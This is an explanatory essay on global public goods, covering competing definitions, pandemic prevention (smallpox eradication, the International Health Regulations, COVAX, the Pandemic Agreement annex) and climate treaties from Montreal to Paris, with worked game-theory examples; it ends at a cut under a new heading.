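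| US assessment, 2024 | Could seriously harm civilisation worldwide | Six hazards | One of the six |

AI appeared early on lists of catastrophes. In 2002, four years before the Task Force reported, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, among the ways humanity could end. He included it because of the number of people it might kill. AI was added to the public-goods lists nearly two decades later, as part of digital policy. *Our Common Agenda* suggested that a global digital compact could promote the regulation of AI, and UN members annexed such a compact to the Pact for the Future. It covers safety as well as human rights and poor countries' access to the technology. Some recent statements call AI safety itself a global public good.

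Pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons appear on both kinds of list, though for different reasons. Ord estimates that an engineered pandemic is more than 300 times as likely as a natural one to destroy humanity's potential, while public-goods lists generally treat infectious disease as one item. Protection from asteroids fits the definition of a public good as well as smallpox eradication does, but no public-goods list in the table includes it. *Our Common Agenda* covers global public goods and "major risks" in separate parts, and for the latter Guterres proposed a regular risk report and an emergency platform.

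In *The Precipice*, Ord describes protection from existential risk as a global public good whose benefits extend to later generations, and predicts that states will undersupply it for that reason. But his figures measure danger, and would be the same if one government were already paying for all the protection the world needed.

### A strict definition and a broad one

Under the strict definition, a global public good must be both non-rival and non-excludable. UNDP applied this test to twelve candidates in 1999. In its ratings, which Carbone reproduces, only peace, health and environmental sustainability fully met both criteria. UNDP rated the ozone layer as rival, because pollution by one country leaves less of it for the others. It rated knowledge, financial stability and free trade as only partly non-excludable. Freedom from poverty met neither criterion, but UNDP could still list it because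 it also considered costs, and judged that those of poverty fall on everyone.

Critics called the concept of global public goods fuzzy, and UNDP responded in 2003 by broadening it to mean goods "in the global public domain". Because policy decides what enters that domain, there could be no fixed list. The broad definition now in use combines cross-border spillovers with an aspiration to universal access. Club de Madrid includes private and club goods if societies regard them as essential or as universal rights, and if supplying them has significant effects abroad. It also cites a 2023 OECD working paper that identifies public goods by whether governments act to expand access to them, aspiring to access for all.

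Three items from the lists show how far apart the definitions are.

| Item | Strict definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine doses | Fail: each dose protects one person, and the seller can refuse to supply it | Pass: vaccination slows the spread of disease abroad, and governments want access for all |
| Drinking water | Fails: water that one household drinks is gone, and a supplier can cut off the next | Passes on access, but most spillovers stay within a river basin |
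| Open trade | Fails: members of a trade agreement can shut outsiders out | Passes on spillovers, and on access if governments want every country to join |

A list entry such as "vaccines" or "health" may refer to the recipe for a vaccine, the doses or the absence of the disease, and whether it is a global public good depends on which is meant. The difference mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries' advance orders for doses crowded out purchases by COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines.

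The broad definition sets no minimum distance for a spillover, which is a weakness in cases like drinking water. A polluted river in Peru can harm people downstream in Brazil, but not people in Norway. Club de Madrid acknowledges that many of the goods it discusses are regional and that it keeps the word "global" by convention.

In 2001 the Peruvian policy scholar Francisco Sagasti and his colleague Keith Bezanson warned the Swedish government against "indiscriminate claims" in the name of global public goods. They argued that using the term loosely could misdirect scarce money and harm the poorest countries most. Sagasti later became president of Peru, and was a member of the working group whose discussions informed Club de Madrid's brief. How the term should be used is still unsettled, and South Africa, with support from the OECD and UNDP, has set up an expert body, the Ubuntu Commission,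 to develop a common framework for the concept by 2027.

The warning about money was reasonable. Kaul wanted rich countries to pay for global public goods from their environment and health budgets, since they benefit too, and to keep aid for the poor. By her account, about a third of aid was already going to global challenges in 1999. Robin Davies, who interviewed her for Devpolicy Talks, cites estimates that about 60 per cent of aid from individual governments was going to them by 2023. The figure depends on the definition used, since the broad one includes water projects and the strict one doesn't.

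### Does the term explain anything?

In *Global Public Goods: Critique of a UN Discourse* (2009), David Long, a scholar of international affairs, and Frances Woolley, an economist, conclude that the term "global public goods" is more useful for persuading people than for analysing problems.

One criticism is that many global public goods count as public only because their names are abstract. Health seems non-rival because one person's good health takes nothing from anyone else's, but health care is rival because a surgeon cannot operate on two people at once. Financial stability is a condition of the whole financial system, so it reaches everyone in that system by definition, and calling it a public good adds no information.

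Long and Woolley also object to treating non-rivalry and non-excludability as one idea, because the two require different policies. Governments need to limit fishing, for example, but may need to widen access to patented knowledge. In an outbreak of avian flu, the spread of the virus, the discovery of a treatment and the supply of pills are separate problems, and the phrase "global public good of health" obscures the differences between them. Long and Woolley would go back to older economic theories about spillovers, clubs and monopolies.

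The complaint about abstraction is strong against entries such as "health", "peace" and "knowledge", but weak against the eradication of smallpox, which is concrete and fully public. Long and Woolley think fully public goods are too rare to deserve a theory of their own. Such goods are less rare in the field of catastrophic risk, since the absence of a worldwide pandemic or a nuclear war is also fully public.

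Long and Woolley's remaining objection concerns power. They argue that calling financial stability a public good favours keeping the existing financial system, whoever profits from it, and they ask whose peace and whose stability the lists refer to. They add that the concept suits UN agencies because it gives them a single reason for many different activities. Kaul, whose work they criticise throughout, had a similar concern about power, fearing that powerful states would decide what counted as good.

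In *Providing (Contested) Global Public Goods*, Kaul (2008) asks why people protest at meetings on trade and finance but not against the international postal system or technical standards. She tentatively answers that disputes arise when a good brings large gains to a few countries and little or nothing to many others, and when those others cannot avoid living with it or helping to supply it. Trade in farm products is one of her examples. By one estimate, developing countries would gain about $42 billion if rich countries removed the tariffs and subsidies that distort this trade. But some countries in sub-Saharan Africa could lose, because they already have preferential access to rich markets. Kaul wants all the affected countries to take part in the negotiations and seek a bargain that leaves each of them better off.

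This answers the complaint about power better than the one about vagueness. If anything in the global public domain can be a global public good, we can no longer infer from the label that states will supply too little of it. Kaul's other defence was practical. She said in 2015 that a good is something somebody has to produce. To produce a new airliner, Boeing arranges for the wheels, the engines and the shell. The word "good" was supposed to make officials plan in the same way and ask who would supply each part of a stable climate or an end to a disease, and a term can be useful for that even if it explains little.

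### What a place on a list leaves open

A government that wants a new international body has to show that states acting separately would supply too little of the good, and that the body could get them to supply more. Being on a list does not prove either point. The countries that share a river can form a commission without involving the rest of the world. One rich state might find it worthwhile to pay for asteroid defence alone. No treaty can prevent a supervolcano from erupting, and each government can store food for its own citizens. The economist Dani Rodrik argues that a country that regulates its finances well gets most of the benefit at home.

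A shared interest in a good doesn't prove that countries will provide it without an institution, either. Club de Madrid suggests that financial stability, cybersecurity and pandemic control are easier to provide than biodiversity or clean water for all, because they are in every country's interest. But in the example of the ten countries, every government wanted all ten disease-monitoring stations and none would build one. Whether a country contributes depends on whether it gains from its own contribution, given what the others do.

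An international body can also suffer from the failure it was meant to correct. Long and Woolley point out that the case for public provision often assumes that governments will succeed where markets fail, although governments can be selfish and badly informed too. Club de Madrid gives the recent examples of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and the World Health Organization, which member states have left chronically short of money. Club de Madrid's *Financing Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026) cites the economist William Nordhaus, who used the term "Westphalian dilemma" for the fact that nobody can oblige a state to join a treaty. The term refers to the 1648 peace associated with state sovereignty.

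## Pandemic prevention: detecting and reporting outbreaks everywhere

Pandemic prevention appears on nearly every list of global public goods, and hardly any government opposes it. Since 1948 states have cooperated on it mostly through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. Together they wiped out smallpox, but during COVID-19 they competed for vaccines. The difference is partly because the parts of pandemic prevention follow different aggregation rules.

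Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, and surveillance, or spotting outbreaks early, nearly is one. An outbreak grows longest where nobody is monitoring for it, but other countries sometimes detect an outbreak that the first one missed. In October 2026 a traveller who had left Uganda without symptoms tested positive for Ebola in Nigeria, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Detection abroad comes late, though, because the virus has already crossed a border.

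Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, or nearly so, but nobody knows which laboratory will succeed, so it makes sense to fund several attempts. Rich states have good reason to do this for their own citizens. In 2020 the United States alone committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying COVID-19 vaccines, and regulators approved the first ones within a year of the virus's discovery.

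The doses themselves are private goods, and governments compete for them when they are scarce.

### Smallpox

In 1967, when the WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox, the disease was still endemic in 31 countries and killed perhaps two million people a year. Smallpox was an unusually good target because the virus infected only humans and its rash was easy to recognise. One dose of vaccine gave long protection, and a freeze-dried form survived tropical heat. Vaccinators at first tried to reach whole populations, but found that they could stop the disease faster by tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

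The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $298 million between 1967 and 1979. The countries that still had smallpox paid about $200 million, and international contributions covered the other $98 million. In a 2007 paper, Scott Barrett put the savings at $1.42 billion a year, based on estimates in the WHO's own history of the campaign. Developing countries gained about $1.07 billion of that, mainly from illness and deaths avoided. Rich countries gained about $350 million, mainly because they could stop vaccinating their own populations. If these savings continue forever, they have a present value of about $47 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate (1.42 ÷ 0.03), or 159 times what the campaign cost.

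The United States saved about $150 million a year. It could have paid the whole international share and recovered the money within a year, which makes the countries involved a privileged group in Olson's sense. Even so, money was hard to raise. In 1966 the WHO's assembly approved the budget that included the campaign with only two votes to spare. The Soviet Union and the United States did cooperate despite the Cold War, and both donated large amounts of vaccine.

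The eradication of smallpox is the greatest success among global public goods, but other diseases have been harder to eradicate. In 1988, governments began a campaign to eradicate polio by 2000. Most people who catch polio have no obvious symptoms, so health workers cannot find outbreaks as easily as they could with smallpox, and fighting has kept vaccinators out of some districts. Twenty-five years after the target date, wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

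### What a government must report

No one can plan a campaign against an undiscovered disease, so for new outbreaks states rely on the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Older versions covered only a few named diseases. After China concealed the early spread of the lung disease SARS in 2002 and 2003, governments rewrote the Regulations to cover any event that might become an international emergency. Governments amended the Regulations again in 2024. The amended text, which accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sets out the following steps.

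| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Local health workers report unusual illness or deaths to higher authorities | Immediately |
| Assessment | National officials assess urgent reports | 48 hours |
| Notification | The national contact point informs the WHO of any event that may be an international emergency | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Verification | If the WHO hears of an event from another source, it asks the government, which must reply | 24 hours |
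| Decision | The WHO's director-general consults the government and a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare an emergency | 48 hours for the government and the director-general to agree, after which the committee meets anyway |
| Advice | The director-general recommends measures, which are not binding | Expires after three months unless renewed |

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the lists officials use to decide which outbreaks they must report to the WHO. They must always report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. They must report cholera, Ebola, yellow fever, several other diseases and any cluster of illness with an unknown cause if at least two of four conditions hold: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant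 risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A government may therefore have to report an outbreak partly because other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade in response.

The Regulations give a reporting government some protection. The WHO generally keeps a notification confidential between itself and the government concerned until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread, or finds that local controls are unlikely to work. Under the 2024 text, the WHO should share what it knows with other states if a government refuses its help and the danger is large enough. The older text only permitted this.

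Protection against travel bans is weaker. A state may go further than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would give the protection it wants. If it turns travellers away or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the affected country can ask for talks. But the Regulations set no penalty for a state that keeps an unjustified ban.

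### South Africa and Omicron

A country that promptly reports an outbreak can face travel restrictions, as South Africa did in November 2021. Scientists there and in Botswana had found a heavily mutated form of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. It announced the finding publicly the next day, and within hours Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. Three days later, the United States barred most non-citizens who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region.

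The WHO had advised against such bans, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. They came at the start of the southern summer, when hotels expected foreign tourists. They also disrupted flights carrying the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to keep sequencing the virus. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. Britain dropped its restrictions in mid-December, when the variant was already spreading rapidly there.

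A travel ban can be reasonable. New Zealand, an island country that closed its border early and quarantined arrivals, kept COVID-19 deaths very low until most adults had been vaccinated. Banning travel from a few countries after a fast-spreading virus has reached many others delays the virus much less. But a government that imposes such a ban has little to lose, since most of the harm falls on foreigners who cannot vote there.

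An invented example shows how bans weaken reporting. Suppose an early report is worth 100 to the rest of the world and 2 to the country that makes it, because foreign help arrives sooner. The country loses 5 from the bans that follow, so reporting leaves it 3 worse off. If it hides the outbreak and the news gets out anyway, it faces the same bans without the early help and loses 5. If the probability that the news gets out is p, the country loses 5p on average by hiding the outbreak. A government that looks only at its own interest will therefore report if 5p is greater than 3, which means p is above 60 per cent.

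The example suggests three ways to increase reporting. The WHO's power to act on unofficial sources makes discovery more likely. Aid for countries that report would raise the benefit of reporting above 2, and restraint by other governments would reduce the loss of 5 from bans. If that loss fell below 2, the government would report even if it were certain it could keep the outbreak secret.

Governments have continued to restrict travel from countries with outbreaks since Omicron. On 17 May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had already reached Uganda. According to the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), the United States then barred non-citizens who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, Canada barred residents of the same three countries for 90 days, and Jordan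 suspended entry for travellers from Congo and Uganda. In June the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked governments to reconsider. He argued that Uganda was sharing information openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little against the disease, allAfrica reported.

Governments had cause for alarm. By 26 August, Congo had confirmed 5,794 cases, 2,786 of them fatal, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In October, after the case in Nigeria, Uganda barred travellers who had been in Congo from passing through its territory, although it had suffered from such restrictions itself in June.

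### COVAX

In 2020 the WHO, the vaccine-buying alliance Gavi, and the vaccine research fund CEPI set up COVAX to share COVID-19 vaccines. Rich and poor countries were meant to buy from a common pool, which would spread the risk that any one vaccine might fail. Each country would receive enough for its most vulnerable people before any country vaccinated everyone. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

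It had delivered a little over 900 million doses by then, and reached one billion in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had shipped nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Gavi credits it with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. That estimate comes from a model, and Gavi helped run the scheme, but even a much smaller number would be a large achievement. The main failure was the delay, because doses did the most good in 2021, when few people had any immunity.

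COVAX had little money in 2020, when rich governments were signing contracts with manufacturers. Canada's contracts and options came to about ten doses per person. COVAX then relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, whose exports largely stopped in the spring of 2021 during a severe wave of infections in India. Rich countries later donated many of their spare doses, but some arrived with little warning and close to their expiry date. When doses became plentiful, several poor countries had too few staff or refrigerators to use them quickly.

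A government that bought doses early was competing for a scarce private good rather than free riding in the ordinary sense, and its voters would have blamed it for waiting. Sharing could still have served rich countries' interests, since uncontrolled spread abroad gives a virus more chances to mutate. But a government got an immediate, certain benefit from each dose used at home and only a share of the global benefit from a dose sent abroad.

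### What preparedness costs

Laboratories and health workers would have to be funded long before anyone knew where the next outbreak would begin. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year. Of this, $26.4 billion was for surveillance, laboratories, staff and other capacities in low- and middle-income countries, and $4.7 billion was for work at the international level. After subtracting what governments and donors could be expected to pay, they estimated the gap in international funding at $10.5 billion a year.

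A panel set up by the G20 group of large economies had arrived at a higher figure in 2021. It added up the shortfalls in surveillance, health systems, medical supplies and international coordination, and called for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding. A UN declaration of October 2026 also calls for closing a gap of $15 billion a year, according to *Just 3 Nations Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* in The Gold Report, a newsletter hostile to the WHO.

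The losses from COVID-19 were far greater. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy would lose $13.8 trillion in output through 2024, compared with its forecasts from before the pandemic. This excludes the value of the lives lost. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers included it in a 2020 estimate for the United States alone, which came to about $16 trillion. Slightly less than half of that was lost output. The rest was the value of early deaths, at $7 million each, and the cost of lasting physical and mental illness.

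Preparedness will not prevent every pandemic, so it is misleading to say only that the IMF's figure would pay for more than 440 years of it at $31.1 billion a year. If a disaster as costly as COVID-19 happens once a century, the average loss is $138 billion a year, and preparedness pays for itself if it cuts that loss by about 23 per cent. If such disasters come every 50 years, a cut of about 11 per cent is enough. Both percentages would be lower if the losses included deaths.

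Nobody knows how large the reduction would be. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries by preparedness, put the United States first and Britain second, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. Laboratories and written plans evidently matter less if political leaders don't act on what they learn. The case for the spending is still strong, because a modest reduction would be enough to justify it and it would also help against ordinary diseases.

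The case for funding surveillance is weaker for a poor country acting alone. All low-income countries together produce less than 1 per cent of the world's output, so they would receive very little of the economic benefit. A health minister facing many malaria deaths has good reason to spend on preventing those first. If rich countries want better surveillance in poor countries, they will have to pay for much of it.

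### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. Its most concrete promise is about access to doses, which countries fought over during COVID-19. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and sell the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet that opposes the agreement.

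Governments postponed the question of what manufacturers would get in return, leaving it to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The annex is meant to settle how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, and who receives the products companies make from them. States cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

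A similar dispute arose in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. Four years later, governments agreed that flu-vaccine makers that receive samples would promise something in return, such as a share of their output. The new annex would extend a similar bargain to other diseases.

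Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that the WHO could not then tell which companies had used a sequence and owed benefits in return. African governments have proposed a system that keeps samples and data under the control of countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it could see the data, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

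Supporters of open access argue that it saves time. When Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genome in January 2020, researchers abroad began designing vaccines within days, without having to sign a contract. Cullinan also reports Pakistan's reply that countries will share quickly if they can see what they get in return, and that finding a sequence somewhere doesn't guarantee timely and lawful access to it.

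A published sequence is a public good. The African proposal would make it a club good, from which laboratories could be excluded, in order to secure vaccine doses, which are private goods. Excluding laboratories would be wasteful, but poor countries have little else to bargain with, and COVAX gave them reason to doubt that they will receive doses without a contract. The best compromise would probably be to release sequences immediately but identify every user, so that the WHO could later collect what companies owe. This would work only if manufacturers were bound to contribute before the emergency began.

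Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO* (2026), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) mentions three more rounds between January and March.

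Few governments reject the aim of detecting outbreaks early and sharing vaccines fairly. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration on pandemics that welcomed the agreement, by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, as allAfrica reported. Most of the 153 could agree to the declaration because it did not oblige anyone to hand over samples or vaccine doses. The agreement's annex would, and the same governments have been stuck on it since July 2025 because one side has to give something up first and neither trusts the other to reciprocate.

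### The amended Regulations and the American withdrawal

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations have gone further than the Pandemic Agreement, partly because they take effect automatically for any country that does not reject them in time. They came into force on 19 September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for outbreaks that threaten to overwhelm health systems in several countries. They also set up a mechanism to find money for countries with weak surveillance, but contributions are voluntary. A new committee oversees how countries carry out the Regulations, and the European Commission's text describes its work as "non-adversarial, non-punitive". Countries still face no formal penalty for hiding an outbreak or imposing an unjustified travel ban.

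The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025 (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Italy did too. The American government argued that the changes could undermine its right to set its own health policy, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. That objection has limited support in the text. The WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, and the Regulations recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. They do require governments to report outbreaks and maintain surveillance, but earlier versions already did.

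The United States has also left the WHO. It gave notice in January 2025 (Ahmad, 2025, *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision*) and says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. It had provided roughly a sixth of the organisation's money, and in May 2025 the remaining members approved a 2026–27 budget about a fifth smaller than first planned.

American officials have criticised the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its susceptibility to political pressure, especially from China. They may be right that it was too slow to challenge Chinese officials in early 2020, but it had no power to enter the country without permission. With less money, the WHO will find it harder to check what governments tell it.

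The United States can still pay for surveillance abroad after leaving the WHO. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health* describes a strategy, published in September 2025, of agreements with individual countries, which must spend more of their own money as American aid declines. For a weakest-link good, such agreements can work well where the partner is willing and the money is sufficient. But the next outbreak may begin in a country that has no agreement with the United States, perhaps because the two governments are on bad terms. American officials would then depend on that country's reports to the WHO.

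## Climate: cutting emissions when each country gains from others' cuts

Climate change mitigation is a summation good, meaning that its benefit depends on the total of all countries' emissions cuts. A country that refuses to cut its greenhouse gas emissions reduces that total only by its own share, whereas one that hides a disease outbreak can endanger every other country. Governments are therefore tempted to free ride on others' cuts. They have been negotiating over mitigation since 1991, yet global emissions in 2025 were about level with the record set in 2024. Over roughly the same period, countries phased out nearly all the chemicals covered by a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

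### Self-enforcing agreements

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked which environmental treaties could survive with no authority to enforce them. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

The ten-country example shows how demanding these tests are. Each unit of protection is now a cut in emissions, which costs the country that makes it 2.5 and is worth 1 to every country. Suppose the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. If there are two members, a cut is worth only 2 to the group, so they make none. If there are three, a cut is worth 3, so each member makes one.

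| Members | Each member's net gain | What a member would get by leaving | What each outsider gets | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No: a third country would gain 0.5 by joining |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | No: members gain by leaving |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | – | No: members gain by leaving |

The stable treaty has three members. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting, because each cut costs 2.5 and brings the pair only 2. The country that left then gets nothing, so it does better to stay. An outsider has no reason to join, because it already gets 3 without cutting and would get only 1.5 as a fourth member. A member of a four-country treaty would gain by leaving for the same reason, since the other three would keep cutting. Larger treaties fail in the same way. The three-member treaty brings the world a net gain of 22.5, compared with 75 if all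 ten countries made cuts.

A stronger threat might keep more countries in the treaty. If all ten agreed to stop cutting as soon as anyone left, a country that left would lose its gain of 7.5. But each of the nine remaining countries would gain 6.5 by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping, so the threat is hard to believe. Barrett's second model treats the treaty as a game that countries repeat indefinitely, and allows only punishments that members would not want to renegotiate when the time came. In both models, treaties did little good when many countries shared the resource.

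Changing the cost of a cut in the example produces Barrett's most discouraging result.

| Cost of a cut | Members of the stable treaty | World's net gain with that treaty | World's net gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

A treaty attracts nearly everyone only when cooperation would achieve little. With 200 countries and a cost of 2.5, the stable treaty would still have three members, and the world would get 1.5 per cent of the possible gain. In Barrett's own models, countries choose how much to cut, not just whether to cut, so the figures differ, but the pattern is similar.

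The number of environmental treaties is therefore weak evidence that they work. According to a study published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Barrett counted more than 140 in 1991, excluding two-country agreements and European directives.

### The Montreal Protocol

Barrett (1999) classed both the ozone layer and the climate as problems that, in their "primitive forms", at least partly resemble a prisoners' dilemma, but governments solved the ozone problem anyway.

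In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996 and gave poorer countries longer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. In 2022 a UN scientific panel projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

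The benefits far exceeded the costs, even for one country. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer up to 2165. Had it acted alone, the benefit would still have been $1,373 billion, 65 times the cost. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values deaths in the distant future, but even a fiftieth of that benefit would have covered the cost. As with smallpox, the countries involved were a privileged group, because at least one of them stood to gain enough to justify acting alone.

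Substitutes were also feasible. The few chemical companies that made most of the world's CFCs could make the replacements too. DuPont, the largest, announced its support for international limits in 1986. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop trading in CFCs with them. In the ten-country example, suppose an outsider loses 0.25 in trade for every country in the treaty. With nine members, the tenth country gets 6.75 if it stays out (9 less 2.25) and 7.5 if it joins, so it joins. With only three members, a fourth country would get 2.25 outside and 1.5 inside, so it stays out. Once the treaty has seven members, every remaining country does better by joining. Such a rule works only if enough countries start together,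 and the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

Poorer countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer and more urgent uses for their money. In 1990, members agreed to pay the extra costs these countries faced in giving up CFCs.

The treaty may deserve less credit than it usually gets. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that governments would have made roughly the same early cuts voluntarily. The agency's figures make that plausible for the United States, but it is a much weaker explanation of why China and India, which were still expanding their use of CFCs, later gave them up.

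### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of nearly forty industrialised countries. On average, these countries were to emit about 5 per cent less in 2008–12 than in 1990. It set no limits for developing countries, although their emissions were growing fastest.

For the United States, the costs and benefits of the Kyoto Protocol looked very different from those of the ozone treaty. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the agency's ozone figures with an estimate by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Fossil fuels, which supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy, also had fewer substitutes, and solar power was still very expensive.

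The Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions on non-members, and its penalty for members was weak. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but it could avoid this by refusing to accept a limit for that period or by leaving. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed in met their limits as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the 1990s and by the recession that began in 2008.

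Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that tighter limits would not have rescued Kyoto, because a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Barrett thought trade restrictions could do this but doubted that governments would carry out severe ones or accept them as legitimate. Only a few products contained CFCs, but nearly all exports take energy to make, so restrictions matched to the problem would disrupt most trade. Barrett recommended separate but linked agreements, each covering one part of the problem, such as a single gas. The 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol fits that advice.

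### Paris and the gap in pledges

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government decides its own contribution and is supposed to submit a more ambitious pledge every five years. A committee reviews compliance but cannot punish anyone. Nearly every country joined, as the theory predicts for a treaty that requires little of its members.

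The cuts that countries have pledged fall well short of what is needed. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculated in October 2026 that emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent from their 2025 level by 2030, and by 45 per cent by 2035, to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as is still possible. If all countries kept their pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

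| What countries do | Warming UNEP projects |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C by 2100, and rising |
| Keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | About 2.1°C |
| Follow the path with the smallest overshoot | A peak of 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 |

Even that last path requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure that anyone can remove that much. In 2025, the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) reported that this was slightly less than in 2024, partly because wildfires released less, while emissions from fossil fuels rose a little.

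The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. It had first left in November 2020 and rejoined three months later, under a new president. In 2025 its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, because demand for electricity grew and power stations burned more coal, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The gap between the world's pledges and its policies appears to have narrowed largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, according to the Mail & Guardian.

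UNEP had estimated a year earlier that the American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to global warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Other countries' cuts can add to the harm from a withdrawal, because burning less oil and coal lowers world prices, which leads a country without limits to burn more. Larch and Wanner (2022), in *The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement*, included this effect, known as leakage, in a model of world trade and found that an American withdrawal would eliminate more than a third of the cuts that countries had pledged, mostly because the United States would no longer make its own.

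### Free riding or conflict at home

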